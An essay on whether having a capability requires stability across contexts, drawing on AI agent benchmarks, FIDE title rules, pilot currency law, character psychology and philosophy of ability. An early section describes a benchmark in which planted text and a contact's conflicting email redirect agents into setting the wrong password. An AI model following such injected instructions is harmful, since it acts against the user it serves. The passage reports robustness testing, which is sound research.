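# Does having a capability require stability across contexts?

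## The question and the terms it needs

A capability is something a person or machine can do, rather than something it happens to do once. People usually ascribe capabilities after seeing a few successes, but success often depends on conditions. A swimmer who manages a mile in a heated pool may not manage it in the sea. Philosophers have long disagreed about how wide a range of conditions someone must succeed in to have an ability. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because an AI system may solve a task and then fail at it when its surroundings change. The question is whether continued success through such changes is part of having a capability, determines how much of it one has, or is a separate property.

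A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like read mail or change records in an app, over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

Two of the 16 models tested in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) serve as an example here. Each model ran 618 errands in nine apps, such as changing the password of a payment account. It ran them once in clean apps and again in apps that usually had four disturbances: a request from someone the user knows that differs from what the user asked for; planted text meant to redirect the agent; a message suggesting changes in an app the errand does not need; and a tool error that leaves unclear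 whether the agent's last change went through. The instruction and the correct end result stayed the same. In the clean apps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92.5% of the time and its GPT-6 Astra 90.8%. With the disturbances, Sol passed 29.5% of the time and Astra 72.5%.

Do the two have the same capability? Anyone who saw only the clean runs would call them equals.

### What can vary while the task stays the same

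It helps to shrink the pair to a single errand, one that Lia and Dipta use as their example. A user tells the agent to change a password to one the user has picked. In the disturbed version a contact named Michael has emailed to suggest a different one. Suppose that both agents set the right password when there is no email, and that when there is one, Astra still sets the right password and Sol sets Michael's. (Who fails on this particular errand is an invention, for illustration.)

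*Achievement* is success at a task on some occasion, or the quality of the best result reached. Both agents here have the same achievement. An achievement doesn't require control over the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. She was able to do it in the thin sense that she did it, but she had no control over the result. *Capability*, or ability, is what the agent can do, and an achievement is at most evidence of it.

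*Context* covers everything about an attempt that can vary while the task stays the same. For a person, that includes fatigue, the light and the opponent. For an agent, it includes the wording of the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the contents of its inbox. The boundary between a system and its context is partly a choice. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the function that scores the next word fragment, so even the procedure for picking a fragment from those scores belongs to the background conditions. So does the prompting strategy, which turns a question into an input. For example, the numbers 23 and 34 can become "What is 23 + 34?" or a request for their sum. They regard this boundary as largely a convention.

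*Stability* is the umbrella term for continued success across attempts and contexts, and it has two parts which are easy to run together.

*Consistency* means getting the same outcome when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successes *p*, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time.

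*Robustness* means keeping up performance when conditions change. Here Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, and cap the result at 1. The same division over all 618 errands gives about 0.80 for Astra and 0.32 for Sol. (The fit is loose, since they leave deliberate attacks out of their own tests and some of the planted texts are attacks in all but name.)

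Consistency and robustness can vary independently. An agent that always sets the right password when the inbox is quiet, but never does when Michael has emailed, is fully consistent in each context and has a robustness of zero. An agent that sets the right password six times in ten, whether or not Michael has emailed, has perfect robustness and a consistency of 0.04. The achievement is the same for both agents, a correctly changed password in a quiet inbox.

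An average can hide all this, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) illustrated with an invented set of scores. Lia and Dipta adapted the example to ten tasks with four attempts each. One agent solves six tasks every time and the other four never. Another solves nine tasks, each on only two or three of the four attempts. Both pass 24 of 40 attempts, or 60%. A user willing to try again gets nine tasks done with the erratic agent and only six with the steady one. But a user who needs every attempt to work can count on the steady agent for six tasks and the erratic one for none.

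The last term, *reliability*, is the hardest to use precisely. In philosophy it is the share of relevant situations, actual or merely possible, in which an attempt succeeds, so it depends on which situations count as relevant. If half of all errands come with disturbances, the figures above put Astra's reliability at about 82% and Sol's at 61%. If fewer than about four errands in a hundred do, Sol comes out very slightly ahead, because it did 1.7 points better in the clean apps. That lead may be chance, since Astra had only one attempt per errand. Only the mix of situations differs between the two calculations.

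AI researchers often use "reliability" in a different sense. Rabanser and colleagues include consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much damage its failures do). Laban and colleagues use the word for something close to consistency. They score repeated runs of one instruction from 0 to 100, then subtract the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 100.

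### Generality and change over time

Generality is success on different tasks. An agent that could change passwords whatever the inbox held, but could do nothing else, would be very stable and very narrow. The distinction is clear enough in that case, but it depends on how the task is described. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, mentions John, who can swim a mile, and Jane, who can swim a mile in very cold water. One could say that Jane does the same thing as John more robustly, or that swimming in cold water is a further task and Jane's ability is more general. "Change the password" and "change the password while a friend urges another one" allow the same two readings. Lia and Dipta count the task as the same as long as the instruction and the correct end result are the same. This rule is sensible, though others are possible.

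Philosophers also use the term "general ability" for something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she cannot serve right now. We can't infer from this how many other strokes she has or how well she serves in wind.

Stability over time is separate too. A retired ski instructor who can no longer get down the slope has lost an ability, whereas a skier who can only manage fresh snow has not lost anything. With AI systems, losing a capability can look the same from outside as having one that works only in some contexts, since companies keep replacing one version of a model with the next. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates.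 The apparent decline came from the scoring rule, which could not handle the newer version's way of formatting code.

### Three views of the pair

On the *requirement view*, a system without enough stability does not have the capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines capability in this way. A model has a capability only if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the questions or prompts are slightly reworded. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, never the outcome of a single item. Someone who holds the requirement view could say that Astra can do these errands, if 72.5% is enough, and that Sol cannot, or can do them only in undisturbed apps.

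The view comes in different strengths. If having a capability requires only success under reworded prompts, both agents might well have it. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success across many questions of the relevant kind under at least one set of background conditions, and they count only the cases in which the model is, roughly, trying to do the task. If the clean apps qualify as a set of background conditions, Sol has the capability on their account, as does Astra.

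On the *degree view*, stability is one of the things that settle how much of a capability a system has. Jaster, in the book *Agents' Abilities* (2020), treats abilities as a matter of success across possible situations, and as something that comes in degrees. A near relative in AI testing appears in Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, who set out several theories of capability without endorsing any one of them. In the simplest, a model's observed score on question *i* is

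φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is its true score on the question, s(xᵢ) is a shift caused by the way the question happens to be phrased, and εᵢ is random noise. They assume that the shifts average out to zero over all the natural phrasings of the question. The model's capability is then the average of θᵢ over questions, and a model that answers correctly under half of the phrasings gets half marks, where a strict requirement view might give it none.

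On the degree view, both agents are capable of the errands, and Astra is more capable. How much more depends on how often disturbances count, as it did with reliability. The answer may not even fit on one scale. Kikkert imagines two surgeons, one of whom succeeds more often at an operation in general, while the other does better with one particular type of patient, so each is the more able surgeon in some sense.

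On the *separate-property view*, capability and stability are distinct properties, so a system can be fully capable but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues call their four dimensions of reliability "independent of raw capability", and add that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. On this view, Sol and Astra are equally capable, and Astra is more robust.

This verdict also depends on where we measure the capability. Laban and colleagues separate a model's aptitude, its 90th-percentile score over repeated runs, from the spread between its good and bad runs. A best-case measure like this can also fall when conditions change. Given four attempts at each errand, Sol solved 96.1% at least once in the clean apps but only 44.0% in the disturbed ones. Lia and Dipta therefore say that the disturbances reduce the strongest models' capability as well as their reliability. Someone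 who wants to call the two agents equally capable has to measure capability in the clean apps.

### Who is asking

The choice between these views would matter less if everyone who heard "the system can do X" took it the same way.

A buyer is likely to hear a claim about an agent's capability as a promise about the buyer's own office, which can be badly wrong. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports that strong agents produced defects in 48.98% of their turns in a baseline set-up, while middling agents in a carefully engineered context produced them in 0.54%. A buyer who went by capability alone would have bought the worse product. Capability still mattered, since weak agents had defects in 52.13% of turns even with the engineered context.

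A safety assessor, by contrast, worries about missing a harmful capability that appears only rarely. An assessor who hears that a system "cannot" do something harmful, such as explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and later learns that it does so one time in fifty, has reason to feel misled. Harding and Sharadin otherwise insist on reliable success, but they allow in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities, any situation in which the model does the thing may be a concern. They conclude that the amount of reliability to require depends on the capability.

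A scientist wants to know what a score is evidence of. Jo and Wilson point out that treating a score as a measure of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is, and that the choice of theory can change the result. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, infers a test-taker's hidden ability from which questions they get right, taking into account how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates because they missed different questions.

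## What claims about who someone is require

"She is an Olympic champion", "he is a grandmaster", "she is a pilot" and "he is sober" are all identity claims, sentences that say who or what someone is. They share the same grammar and the present tense, but they require very different things to be true of the person's life. Two tests show how they differ. One is whether the claim stays true through a lapse, when the person fails once or stops for a while. The other is whether it stays true through a change of setting, when the person does well in the usual surroundings but badly elsewhere.

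### Champions and grandmasters

An Olympic champion is someone who has won an Olympic event. She remains one even if she comes last in every later race or gives up the sport the next morning. If she won the 1,500 metres in a slow, tactical race on a cool evening, and would have lost at a faster pace or in the heat, she is no less a champion. "Nobel laureate" and "murderer" work the same way.

Claims like these require the achievement itself, not just the ability. Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* that the crown at the Olympic Games goes to those who compete, not to the strongest or the most beautiful. His point there is about happiness, which he thinks takes activity as well as a good state of mind. Only a fault in the event itself can undo the claim. Ben Johnson came first in the 100 metres at the 1988 Games in Seoul and lost the gold medal days later because he failed a drugs test.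 If he had run clean, he would have kept the medal even if he had lost every race for the next ten years.

A chess player usually needs more than one good result to become a grandmaster, but keeps the title regardless of later results. Under the rules that FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has applied since January 2024, players usually earn the title through norms, which are tournament results of a set standard. The norms must cover at least 27 games, which usually means three norms, since most take at least nine games each. For each norm, the player must perform at a level of 2600 or better against opponents whose ratings average at least 2380. Performance is the opponents' average rating plus or minus an amount that depends on the share of points scored. For example, FIDE's table adds 220 for seven points from nine games (78%), so that score against opponents averaging 2380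 gives a performance of 2600, the minimum for a norm.

FIDE also requires some variety in the games. At least a third of the opponents, and never fewer than three, must be grandmasters. The opponents must normally include players from at least two federations other than the candidate's own. One norm has to come from a large individual tournament or from one of several major events. These rules require modest robustness, and they apply only to standard chess played over a board, so someone who is hopeless at five-minute games can be a grandmaster. That limit can change, though. In a pilot scheme for 2026, FIDE accepts norms from approved tournaments that give each player as little as 45 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move, but counts no more than one such norm toward any title.

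More surprisingly, candidates may disregard some bad results. In most tournaments, a player who has reached the norm standard before the last round may leave out the later games, as long as the games that still count are sufficient in number and against the right mix of opponents. The candidate must also have had a rating of at least 2500 "at some time", but that rating need not appear on any published list. A player can reach it in the middle of a tournament and disregard all later results, even if they lose every remaining game.

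The rules also don't limit how many poor tournaments may lie between the good ones. A player who makes three norms in fifty attempts qualifies just like one who makes three in three. FIDE requires players to reach a high level several times, but not to maintain it. The title is valid for life. FIDE can take it away for cheating in the tournaments behind the application, or for abusing the title or rating system, but not for weak play. Anyone who wants to know how strong a grandmaster is today has to look up the player's rating, which falls with defeats.

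WESPA (2026), the body for English-language Scrabble, also awards its titles for life, partly to "reward excellence combined with consistency". In both chess and Scrabble, repeated success seems to serve mainly as evidence of skill, since one brilliant week might be luck. The chess federation FIDE drops the need for repetition when a single event is hard enough. According to its *Table for Direct Titles effective from 1 January 2026*, a player who reaches the last eight of the Women's World Cup earns the title of woman grandmaster outright. The only other condition is that she has had a rating of 2100 at some point.

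### Pilots and runners

Aviation regulators take the opposite approach and look only at the recent past. In the US, *Recent flight experience* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) requires a pilot in command who carries passengers to have made at least three takeoffs and three landings in the preceding 90 days, handling the controls alone. Those takeoffs and landings must have been in an aircraft of the same category and class, and of the same type if that type requires its own rating. Airline pilots and some others come under separate provisions.

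A private pilot whose last flight was 91 days ago still has her licence, and anyone would still call her a pilot. But she may not carry passengers until she has made three takeoffs and landings without them in daylight, which she can do in a morning. The rule separates two things that "she is a pilot" combines, a qualification that survives the gap and a readiness that the law presumes has faded.

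The rule also sets different requirements for different flying conditions. To carry people at night, a pilot needs three takeoffs and three full-stop landings made between an hour after sunset and an hour before sunrise, so daytime landings do not count. To fly by instruments, in cloud for example, she must have performed six instrument approaches, carried out holding procedures and tracked courses by electronic navigation within the preceding six calendar months. If she has fallen short of these instrument requirements for more than six months, she can no longer catch up by practising, and an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person has to check her proficiency.

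The rule does not measure how often the pilot succeeds. Nobody grades the three landings, and a pilot is surely no worse on day 91 than on day 90. The law uses recent practice as a proxy for skill, assuming that skill fades without use and that practice in one setting does not maintain it in another.

Everyday claims about practice are looser. Calling someone a runner requires that she keeps running, but not that she runs well or in every setting. A runner who spends three weeks in bed with flu is still a runner, and so, probably, is one with a broken leg who means to start again in spring. Someone who hasn't run for ten years used to be a runner. How long the gap can be depends on how often people usually do the activity, so a person who votes once every few years can be a regular voter. Someone who only runs on a treadmill is also a runner, even if she couldn't manage a mountain path.

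### Sober people and vegetarians

"He is sober" can mean that a man is not drunk this evening. When said of someone recovering from alcoholism, it usually means that he has stopped drinking altogether. Many people in recovery count the days since their last drink and start again from zero after a single drink. The setting makes no difference, so a man who drinks only at weddings is not sober in this sense.

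Vegetarians get more leeway, though people disagree about how much. A woman who finds out that last night's soup contained chicken stock is still a vegetarian. If she knowingly eats a slice of ham at a party, some friends will say that she slipped and others that she was never really a vegetarian. If she eats ham every Christmas, she isn't one. Being a vegetarian seems to require a policy of not eating meat and a nearly perfect record of following it.

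In an example from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a single boy who does not play with trucks refutes "All boys play with trucks", but "Boys play with trucks" remains true. Linguists call the second kind of sentence a generic. Generics are about groups, but the same contrast applies to the days of one person's life. A single drink makes "He has not had a drink since March" false, while "She runs before work" can be true even if she stays in bed on many mornings. "He is sober" belongs with the first, "she is a runner" belongs with the second, and "she is a vegetarian" is somewhere in between.

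An unbroken record is a strict requirement, but it covers only what has actually happened. Imagine a man with a drinking problem who spends a year sober at a remote weather station where there is no alcohol. His record is perfect, but it doesn't show whether he would have stayed sober with a bar next door. His sister may well want to know that before she asks him to look after her house, where she keeps alcohol. She is asking whether his sobriety is robust, meaning whether it would hold in situations that have not come up.

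### What children infer from a noun

Listeners may still hear an answer to the sister's question in the words alone. In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, Gelman and Heyman (1999) told 115 children aged five and seven about invented people, such as a girl named Rose who eats a lot of carrots. Half of the children then heard a noun, "She is a carrot-eater," and the other half heard a verb phrase, "She eats carrots whenever she can." The children then judged how lasting the habit was, answering questions about Rose's past and future and about different surroundings, such as a family in which nobody liked carrots.

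Children who heard Rose called a "carrot-eater" judged her habit to be significantly more stable, over time and across contexts, than children who heard that she eats carrots "whenever she can." The facts about Rose were the same. If anything, the wording should have had the opposite effect, because, as Foroni and Rothbart (2011) point out in *Category Boundaries and Category Labels*, eating carrots "whenever she can" describes a more extreme tendency than being a carrot-eater. They also report that Walton and Banaji (2004) found similar results with college students, even when the students made up the nouns themselves.

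"Carrot-eater" was new to the children, so results with it may not carry over to words people already know. Gelman (2025) notes in *Childhood Essentialism* that with familiar expressions, conventional phrasing also affects what people conclude. Roberts and Horne, in *The effect of trait labels on the perception of clinical disorders*, raise the same doubt about descriptions of patients. Still, familiar nouns can matter too. In research that Gelman reviews, children showed more interest and persistence when adults asked them to "do science" than when adults asked them to "be scientists". Her explanation is that the noun suggests a special and lasting kind of person, and a child may not feel she is one.

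The experiment measures what people infer from a label, which doesn't establish what must be true for the label to apply. For example, one murder is enough to make someone a murderer, but a listener who treats "murderer" like "carrot-eater" will expect the person to kill again. This may be part of why people arguing about labels make no progress. The speaker defends the label by pointing to the event, while the listener objects to the stability it seems to imply.

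### Aristotle's firm state

Stability is part of what some claims mean, and the oldest account of such claims is Aristotle's. In Book II of the *Ethics*, he holds that people acquire moral virtues by habit. Nobody can train a stone to move upwards, even by throwing it up ten thousand times, but a person who keeps doing just acts becomes just.

In Chapter 4, Aristotle considers an objection. If people become just by doing just acts, they would seem to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically must already know grammar. He replies that a person can write a correct sentence without knowing grammar, by chance or at someone else's suggestion. For virtue, he adds three conditions on the person who acts: she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from what W. D. Ross translates as "a firm and unchangeable character".

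A coward who stands his ground once has done what a brave man would do, but he is still not brave. Repeating the act isn't enough either, because the motive also matters. A shopkeeper who gives correct change every day for forty years only because he is afraid of losing customers has the record of an honest man but not the motive. He might stop giving correct change if he knew that no customer would ever find out.

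Aristotle does not extend this to skill. He says that what a craftsman makes has its goodness in itself, so it is enough for the product to turn out a certain way, and that knowledge is the only one of the three conditions that applies to having a craft. Someone who writes a correct sentence by accident is still not a grammarian. But a potter who dislikes pots and intends to give up tomorrow is just as much a potter today. Anyone who argues from virtue to ability in general, and claims that a capability also requires a firm state, has to explain why this contrast does not undermine the argument.

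Aristotle gives some idea of how firm a good character must be when he calls virtuous activities more durable even than knowledge of the sciences, in Book I of the Nicomachean Ethics. A good person who suffers what Priam suffered at Troy will not be blessed, but he will never do hateful or mean things. He will bear what happens as well as anyone could, just as a good general makes the best use of the army he has and a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the hides he gets. Nobody concludes from poor shoes made of poor hides that the shoemaker has lost his craft. A change-of-setting test should therefore check whether the shoemaker or the general still does the best that the conditions allow.

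### Do people have such traits?

Whether many people are like this is an empirical question, and the first large attempt to answer it was a study of honesty. In *Studies in the nature of character*, Hartshorne, May and colleagues (1928) gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when it looked as though nobody would find out. In one experiment, they collected pupils' test papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with a key so that pupils could mark their own work. Comparing the marked papers with the record revealed any improved answers. In another, pupils had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score showed a pupil had peeked. The researchers also left coins where children could pocket them, let pupils report their own results in athletic contests, and set tests to do at home.

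A few children would cheat almost anywhere. Of 245 pupils whom May tested at a Manhattan school, 3% cheated even when teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible, according to *Time*. In general, though, a pupil's behaviour in one setting was a poor guide to their behaviour in another. The average correlation between one kind of honesty test and another was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow a bell curve, the more honest of two randomly chosen pupils on one test has about a 57% chance of also being the more honest on the other, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

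Repeating the same kind of test gave a very different result. In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett describe pupils who took two versions of a general-knowledge test about six months apart, with an answer key in reach both times. The correlation between copying on the first and on the second was about 0.8. In the terms used here, the pupils' conduct was fairly consistent but not robust. Hartshorne and colleagues concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations, not a single trait. Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and thought this went too far, because he found a modest general tendency across the more reliable tests.

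A correlation of 0.23 describes how children compare with each other, not how often any one child was honest. If nearly every child were honest on nearly every test, the few lapses might fall at random and the correlations could be close to zero. So the result is compatible with some children never having cheated at anything. But it does mean that one honest act is not good evidence about the next one in a different setting, though people often treat it as if it were.

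Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) showed that the problem was general by reviewing decades of research on traits such as dependency, aggression and rigidity. When researchers compared trait scores from questionnaires with what people did in other settings, the correlation was usually between 0.20 and 0.30, which Mischel called the "personality coefficient". At a correlation of 0.30, one measure accounts for 9% (0.30 squared) of the differences between people on the other. Mischel found more consistency in intelligence and other cognitive abilities, so the evidence against stable character is not automatically evidence against stable skills.

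The philosopher John Doris turned these findings against Aristotle, first in an article of 1998 and then in the book *Lack of Character* (2002). His argument is short. If people typically had broad traits such as honesty or compassion, their behaviour would be much the same across very different situations that call for the trait. Systematic observation shows that it isn't. So people typically do not have such traits. (Doris's vocabulary is almost the reverse of the one used here: he calls sameness across different situations "consistency", and sameness over repeated similar situations "stability".)

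Doris also relies on experiments in which trivial features of a situation had large effects. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. A compassionate person would presumably notice suffering even when in a mild hurry. Doris accepts that people differ in lasting ways, but he thinks these differences are narrow. For example, someone may be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but show no courage anywhere else.

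Defenders of Aristotle can reply that he never expected virtue to be common. If most people lack a firm character, then most experimental subjects will behave like people who lack one. This seems right, and Doris's argument is only about what is typical. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer use words like "honest" and "brave", in Aristotle's sense, to describe ordinary acquaintances, which is what people mostly use them for.

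### Averages, patterns and distributions

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued against Mischel in 1979 that single acts are bad measurements, just as one question is a bad test of a pupil's mathematics, because too much else affects the result. In his studies, people recorded their feelings and behaviour daily for several weeks, and Epstein compared odd-numbered days with even-numbered ones. The correlation between one day and another was usually below 0.30, but the correlation between averages over many days was often above 0.80.

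A standard formula from mental testing shows why. If single tests correlate at *r*, the totals of two sets of *k* such tests correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single tests correlate at *r* = 0.23, as in the honesty studies, sets of nine tests should correlate at 0.73, and sets of 25 at 0.88. A weak relation between single acts can therefore imply a strong relation between long-run averages.

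In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake pointed out a gap in Epstein's reply. Averaging over days mostly shows that people are consistent from day to day in their usual lives, and may not show that they are consistent across different kinds of situation. Mischel and Peake followed 63 college students on 19 measures of conscientiousness, such as handing in work on time and keeping appointments. Each measure was fairly stable over time, but the average correlation between two measures was only about 0.13, even after each was averaged over repeated occasions. A student with perfect notes might have a filthy room. The formula still gives 0.74 for totals over 19 such measures, so Epstein can call a student conscientious overall, but he can't say on that basis that she will be on time tomorrow.

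Mischel later looked for consistency in how a person's behaviour varies between situations. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer camp for those with behavioural problems, where observers recorded each child for an average of 167 hours. They noted how each child reacted in five types of situation, including being teased by another child, praised by an adult and warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, though one lashed out when teased and the other when warned by an adult. For each situation, the researchers measured how much more or less each child showed a behaviour than the others did, then compared these profiles across two halves of the data. The profiles correlated at 0.47 on average for verbal aggression, and less for other behaviour. In a 1995 paper, Mischel and Shoda described personality in terms of such if-then patterns,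 for example that a child shouts if someone teases him but not if an adult warns him.

A believer in virtue might welcome this kind of stability. Aristotle thought that brave people stand firm or retreat depending on which is right, and that is an if-then pattern too. But whether a pattern is a virtue also depends on which conditions the conduct varies with. A just person's conduct should vary with what others are owed. A pattern that varies with whether an answer key is lying on the desk is not justice, even if it is perfectly stable.

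William Fleeson's 2001 studies suggest how the two sides could both be right. Several times a day for two to three weeks, people reported how they had just been behaving, such as how talkative, hardworking or kind they had been. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, and even introverts had talkative hours. Yet each person's average was almost perfectly stable from one part of the period to another, and how widely they varied around it was also stable, though less so. On this view a trait is a distribution of behaviour. Calling someone outgoing tells us where the middle of her distribution is, but not how she will behave in most particular hours. Because people were describing themselves, the reports may make them look steadier than they are, though that hardly explains why they reported so much variation.

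### Which claims need stability

Calling a colleague honest may mean that over the years she deceives people less than most do. The evidence is compatible with this being true of plenty of people, and a lapse does not refute it. It may mean something narrower, such as that she can be trusted with the petty cash. That requires consistency in one kind of setting and does not imply that she is honest on her tax return. The repeated answer-key test suggests that traits this narrow are real. Or it may mean what Aristotle meant, that she would act honestly wherever honesty was called for and for the right reasons. The research does not show that nobody is like that, but a good record in familiar surroundings is weak evidence of it, and few of the people we call honest have ever had a thorough test.

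Of these claims, only "honest" requires robustness in situations that may never arise. "Olympic champion" requires no stability, and "grandmaster" requires a few repetitions before the award and none after it. "Runner" requires that an activity keep recurring, with room for gaps. "Sober" allows no gaps, but it covers only the occasions that have come up. The present tense and the noun are the same throughout, so the different requirements must come from what people use each claim for. A champion's title records a win, which no later failure changes, whereas we call people honest largely to decide whether to trust them with something new.

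## What it is to have an ability

"She can swim" is also a claim about more than what someone has done. It can be true of a woman who is asleep or who has not been near water for a year. A theory of ability therefore has to cover situations other than the actual one, including some that will never occur. Most philosophers who work on the subject accept this, but they disagree about how many of those situations the person must succeed in.

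### Ability as possibility

On the least demanding theory, S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one relevant possible situation. A possible situation is a way things might go, whether or not they ever do. We settle which situations are relevant by holding some facts fixed and letting the rest vary. Suppose somebody has stolen Jane's bicycle. If we hold only her legs and her sense of balance fixed, she rides it in some of the relevant situations, so she can ride it. If we also hold the theft fixed, she rides it in none of them, so she can't. Each answer seems right in some contexts, which supports the theory. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, calls the theory possibilism. It comes from logic and linguistics, where "can" usually expresses possibility.

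The theory does not require stability. It implies that doing something once proves that one is able to do it, as long as the actual situation is a relevant one. Peter Geach accepted this in 1957 when he wrote that "what a man does, he can do". That is true of what Alfred Mele calls *simple ability*, which he contrasts with *intentional ability*, which requires some control over the result. The person who rolled a six had only simple ability. Philosophers disagree about how much control intentional ability requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference between the two may be one of degree.

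Anthony Kenny gave a similar example in 1975, of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and could not do it again. Kenny's argument about playing cards is a stronger objection to the possibility theory. Anyone is able to take a card that is red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody is able to take a red one on request, or a black one. On the possibility theory, my ability to take a card that is red or black means that there is a relevant situation in which I take one. The card in that situation is either red or black. If it is red, there is a relevant situation in which I take a red card, so the theory implies that I am able to take a red card. If it is black, the theory implies that I am able to take a black one. Either way, it implies that I have an ability I lack.

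As Jaster points out, the theory also leaves no room for degrees of ability. A champion and a beginner each hit the bullseye in at least one relevant situation, so both count as having the ability, and the theory gives no further basis for comparing them. Some philosophers, including Kikkert, still tie ability to possibility but require success across a set of nearby situations. This change seems right, and it works by adding a stability requirement.

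### What someone would do if they tried

According to the *conditional analysis*, S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. G. E. Moore made the idea famous in 1912, as part of an argument that people could often have acted otherwise even if everything they do is determined in advance. Harding and Sharadin's account of what AI models can do derives from this analysis. To test the conditional, we consider the possible situation most like the actual one except that S tries, and check whether S does A there.

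So this theory also rests on one situation, but we can't choose which. Suppose a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. Because she tried, the relevant situation is the actual one. It is therefore false that she would have holed the putt if she had tried, and the conditional analysis implies that she was unable to hole it. That seems wrong, because good golfers sometimes miss easy putts. The analysis also implies that Kenny's darts player is able to hit the bull on the one throw that hits it by a fluke. Abilities would then come and go from one attempt to the next.

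A defender can say that the analysis is only about the ability to do something on a particular occasion. On this view, the golfer kept her general ability to hole such putts and lacked only the ability to hole this one. But Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that the defender must then say that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips through your fingers, you were not able to pick it up. The defender also still needs a separate theory of general ability, which is what most people mean when they say that someone can putt.

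Keith Lehrer found a different fault in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of small, round, red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to touch one. Yet it may well be true that he would have taken one if he had chosen to, since he would only have made that choice if the aversion had gone. Similarly, a patient in a coma would raise her arm if she tried, because she would only try if she were awake. The problem in Lehrer's example is that he cannot try, rather than that his success is unstable, since he might succeed every time he tried.

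In 1999 Christopher Peacocke added the condition that the situation in which the person tries must be a close one, roughly one we cannot safely rule out. This resolves the example of the sweets but not that of the golfer, because the golfer actually tried.

### Finks, masks and dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way to a certain trigger. For example, a fragile glass tends to break when something strikes it. The obvious conditional analysis also fails for dispositions. On that analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if something struck it. It fails for two reasons that turned out to matter for abilities.

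A *fink* removes a disposition when its trigger arrives. A crystal glass that would turn to steel if anything were about to hit it is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. An ordinary fuse does much the same to a live wire, which is disposed to conduct electricity but goes dead as soon as a conductor touches it. A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A glass full of styrofoam packaging is as fragile as ever, but the packaging would keep it from breaking.

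In the 2000s, philosophers known as the "new dispositionalists" argued that abilities are a kind of disposition, and that the old counterexamples to Moore involved finks and masks. A gust of wind that carries a good golfer's ball off line masks her ability to hole the putt. Drunkenness or a rocking boat can mask a gymnast's ability to do a handstand. Michael Fara proposed in 2008 that a person has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed, in those circumstances, to do A when she tries.

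On this theory, the stability belongs mainly to the person and only indirectly to her results. Her training, strength and balance have to stay as they are, but she can fail repeatedly and still have the ability, as long as something interferes each time. This matches how people talk, since they still say that the gymnast can do a handstand after she falls over on a boat.

Lehrer's sweets look like a fink in reverse, as when a dead wire is attached to a device that would switch it on if something touched it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is not disposed to conduct now. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter explains that dispositionalists treat Lehrer's man the same way. They say he lacks the ability but would gain it along with the power to try. Fara's own defence was that nothing is disposed to respond to a trigger that cannot occur. For example, he said that a rubber ball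 nailed to a wall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke objected that nailing a ball to a wall surely doesn't take away its bounciness.

Vetter and Jaster side with Clarke, and use an imagined case to show how abilities and dispositions differ. A woman is in a coma that stops her from having any thoughts but leaves intact every mechanism that would take her from one thought to the next. She keeps all her dispositions for mental arithmetic, but in at least one good sense she can't add 279 and 315 in her head.

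Their other objection concerns stability. A disposition has to show itself fairly regularly when its trigger occurs, unless something interferes, but some abilities don't have to. Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, his world record, but he almost always failed to do so when he tried. Kenny even thought that one performance might suffice in exceptional cases, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

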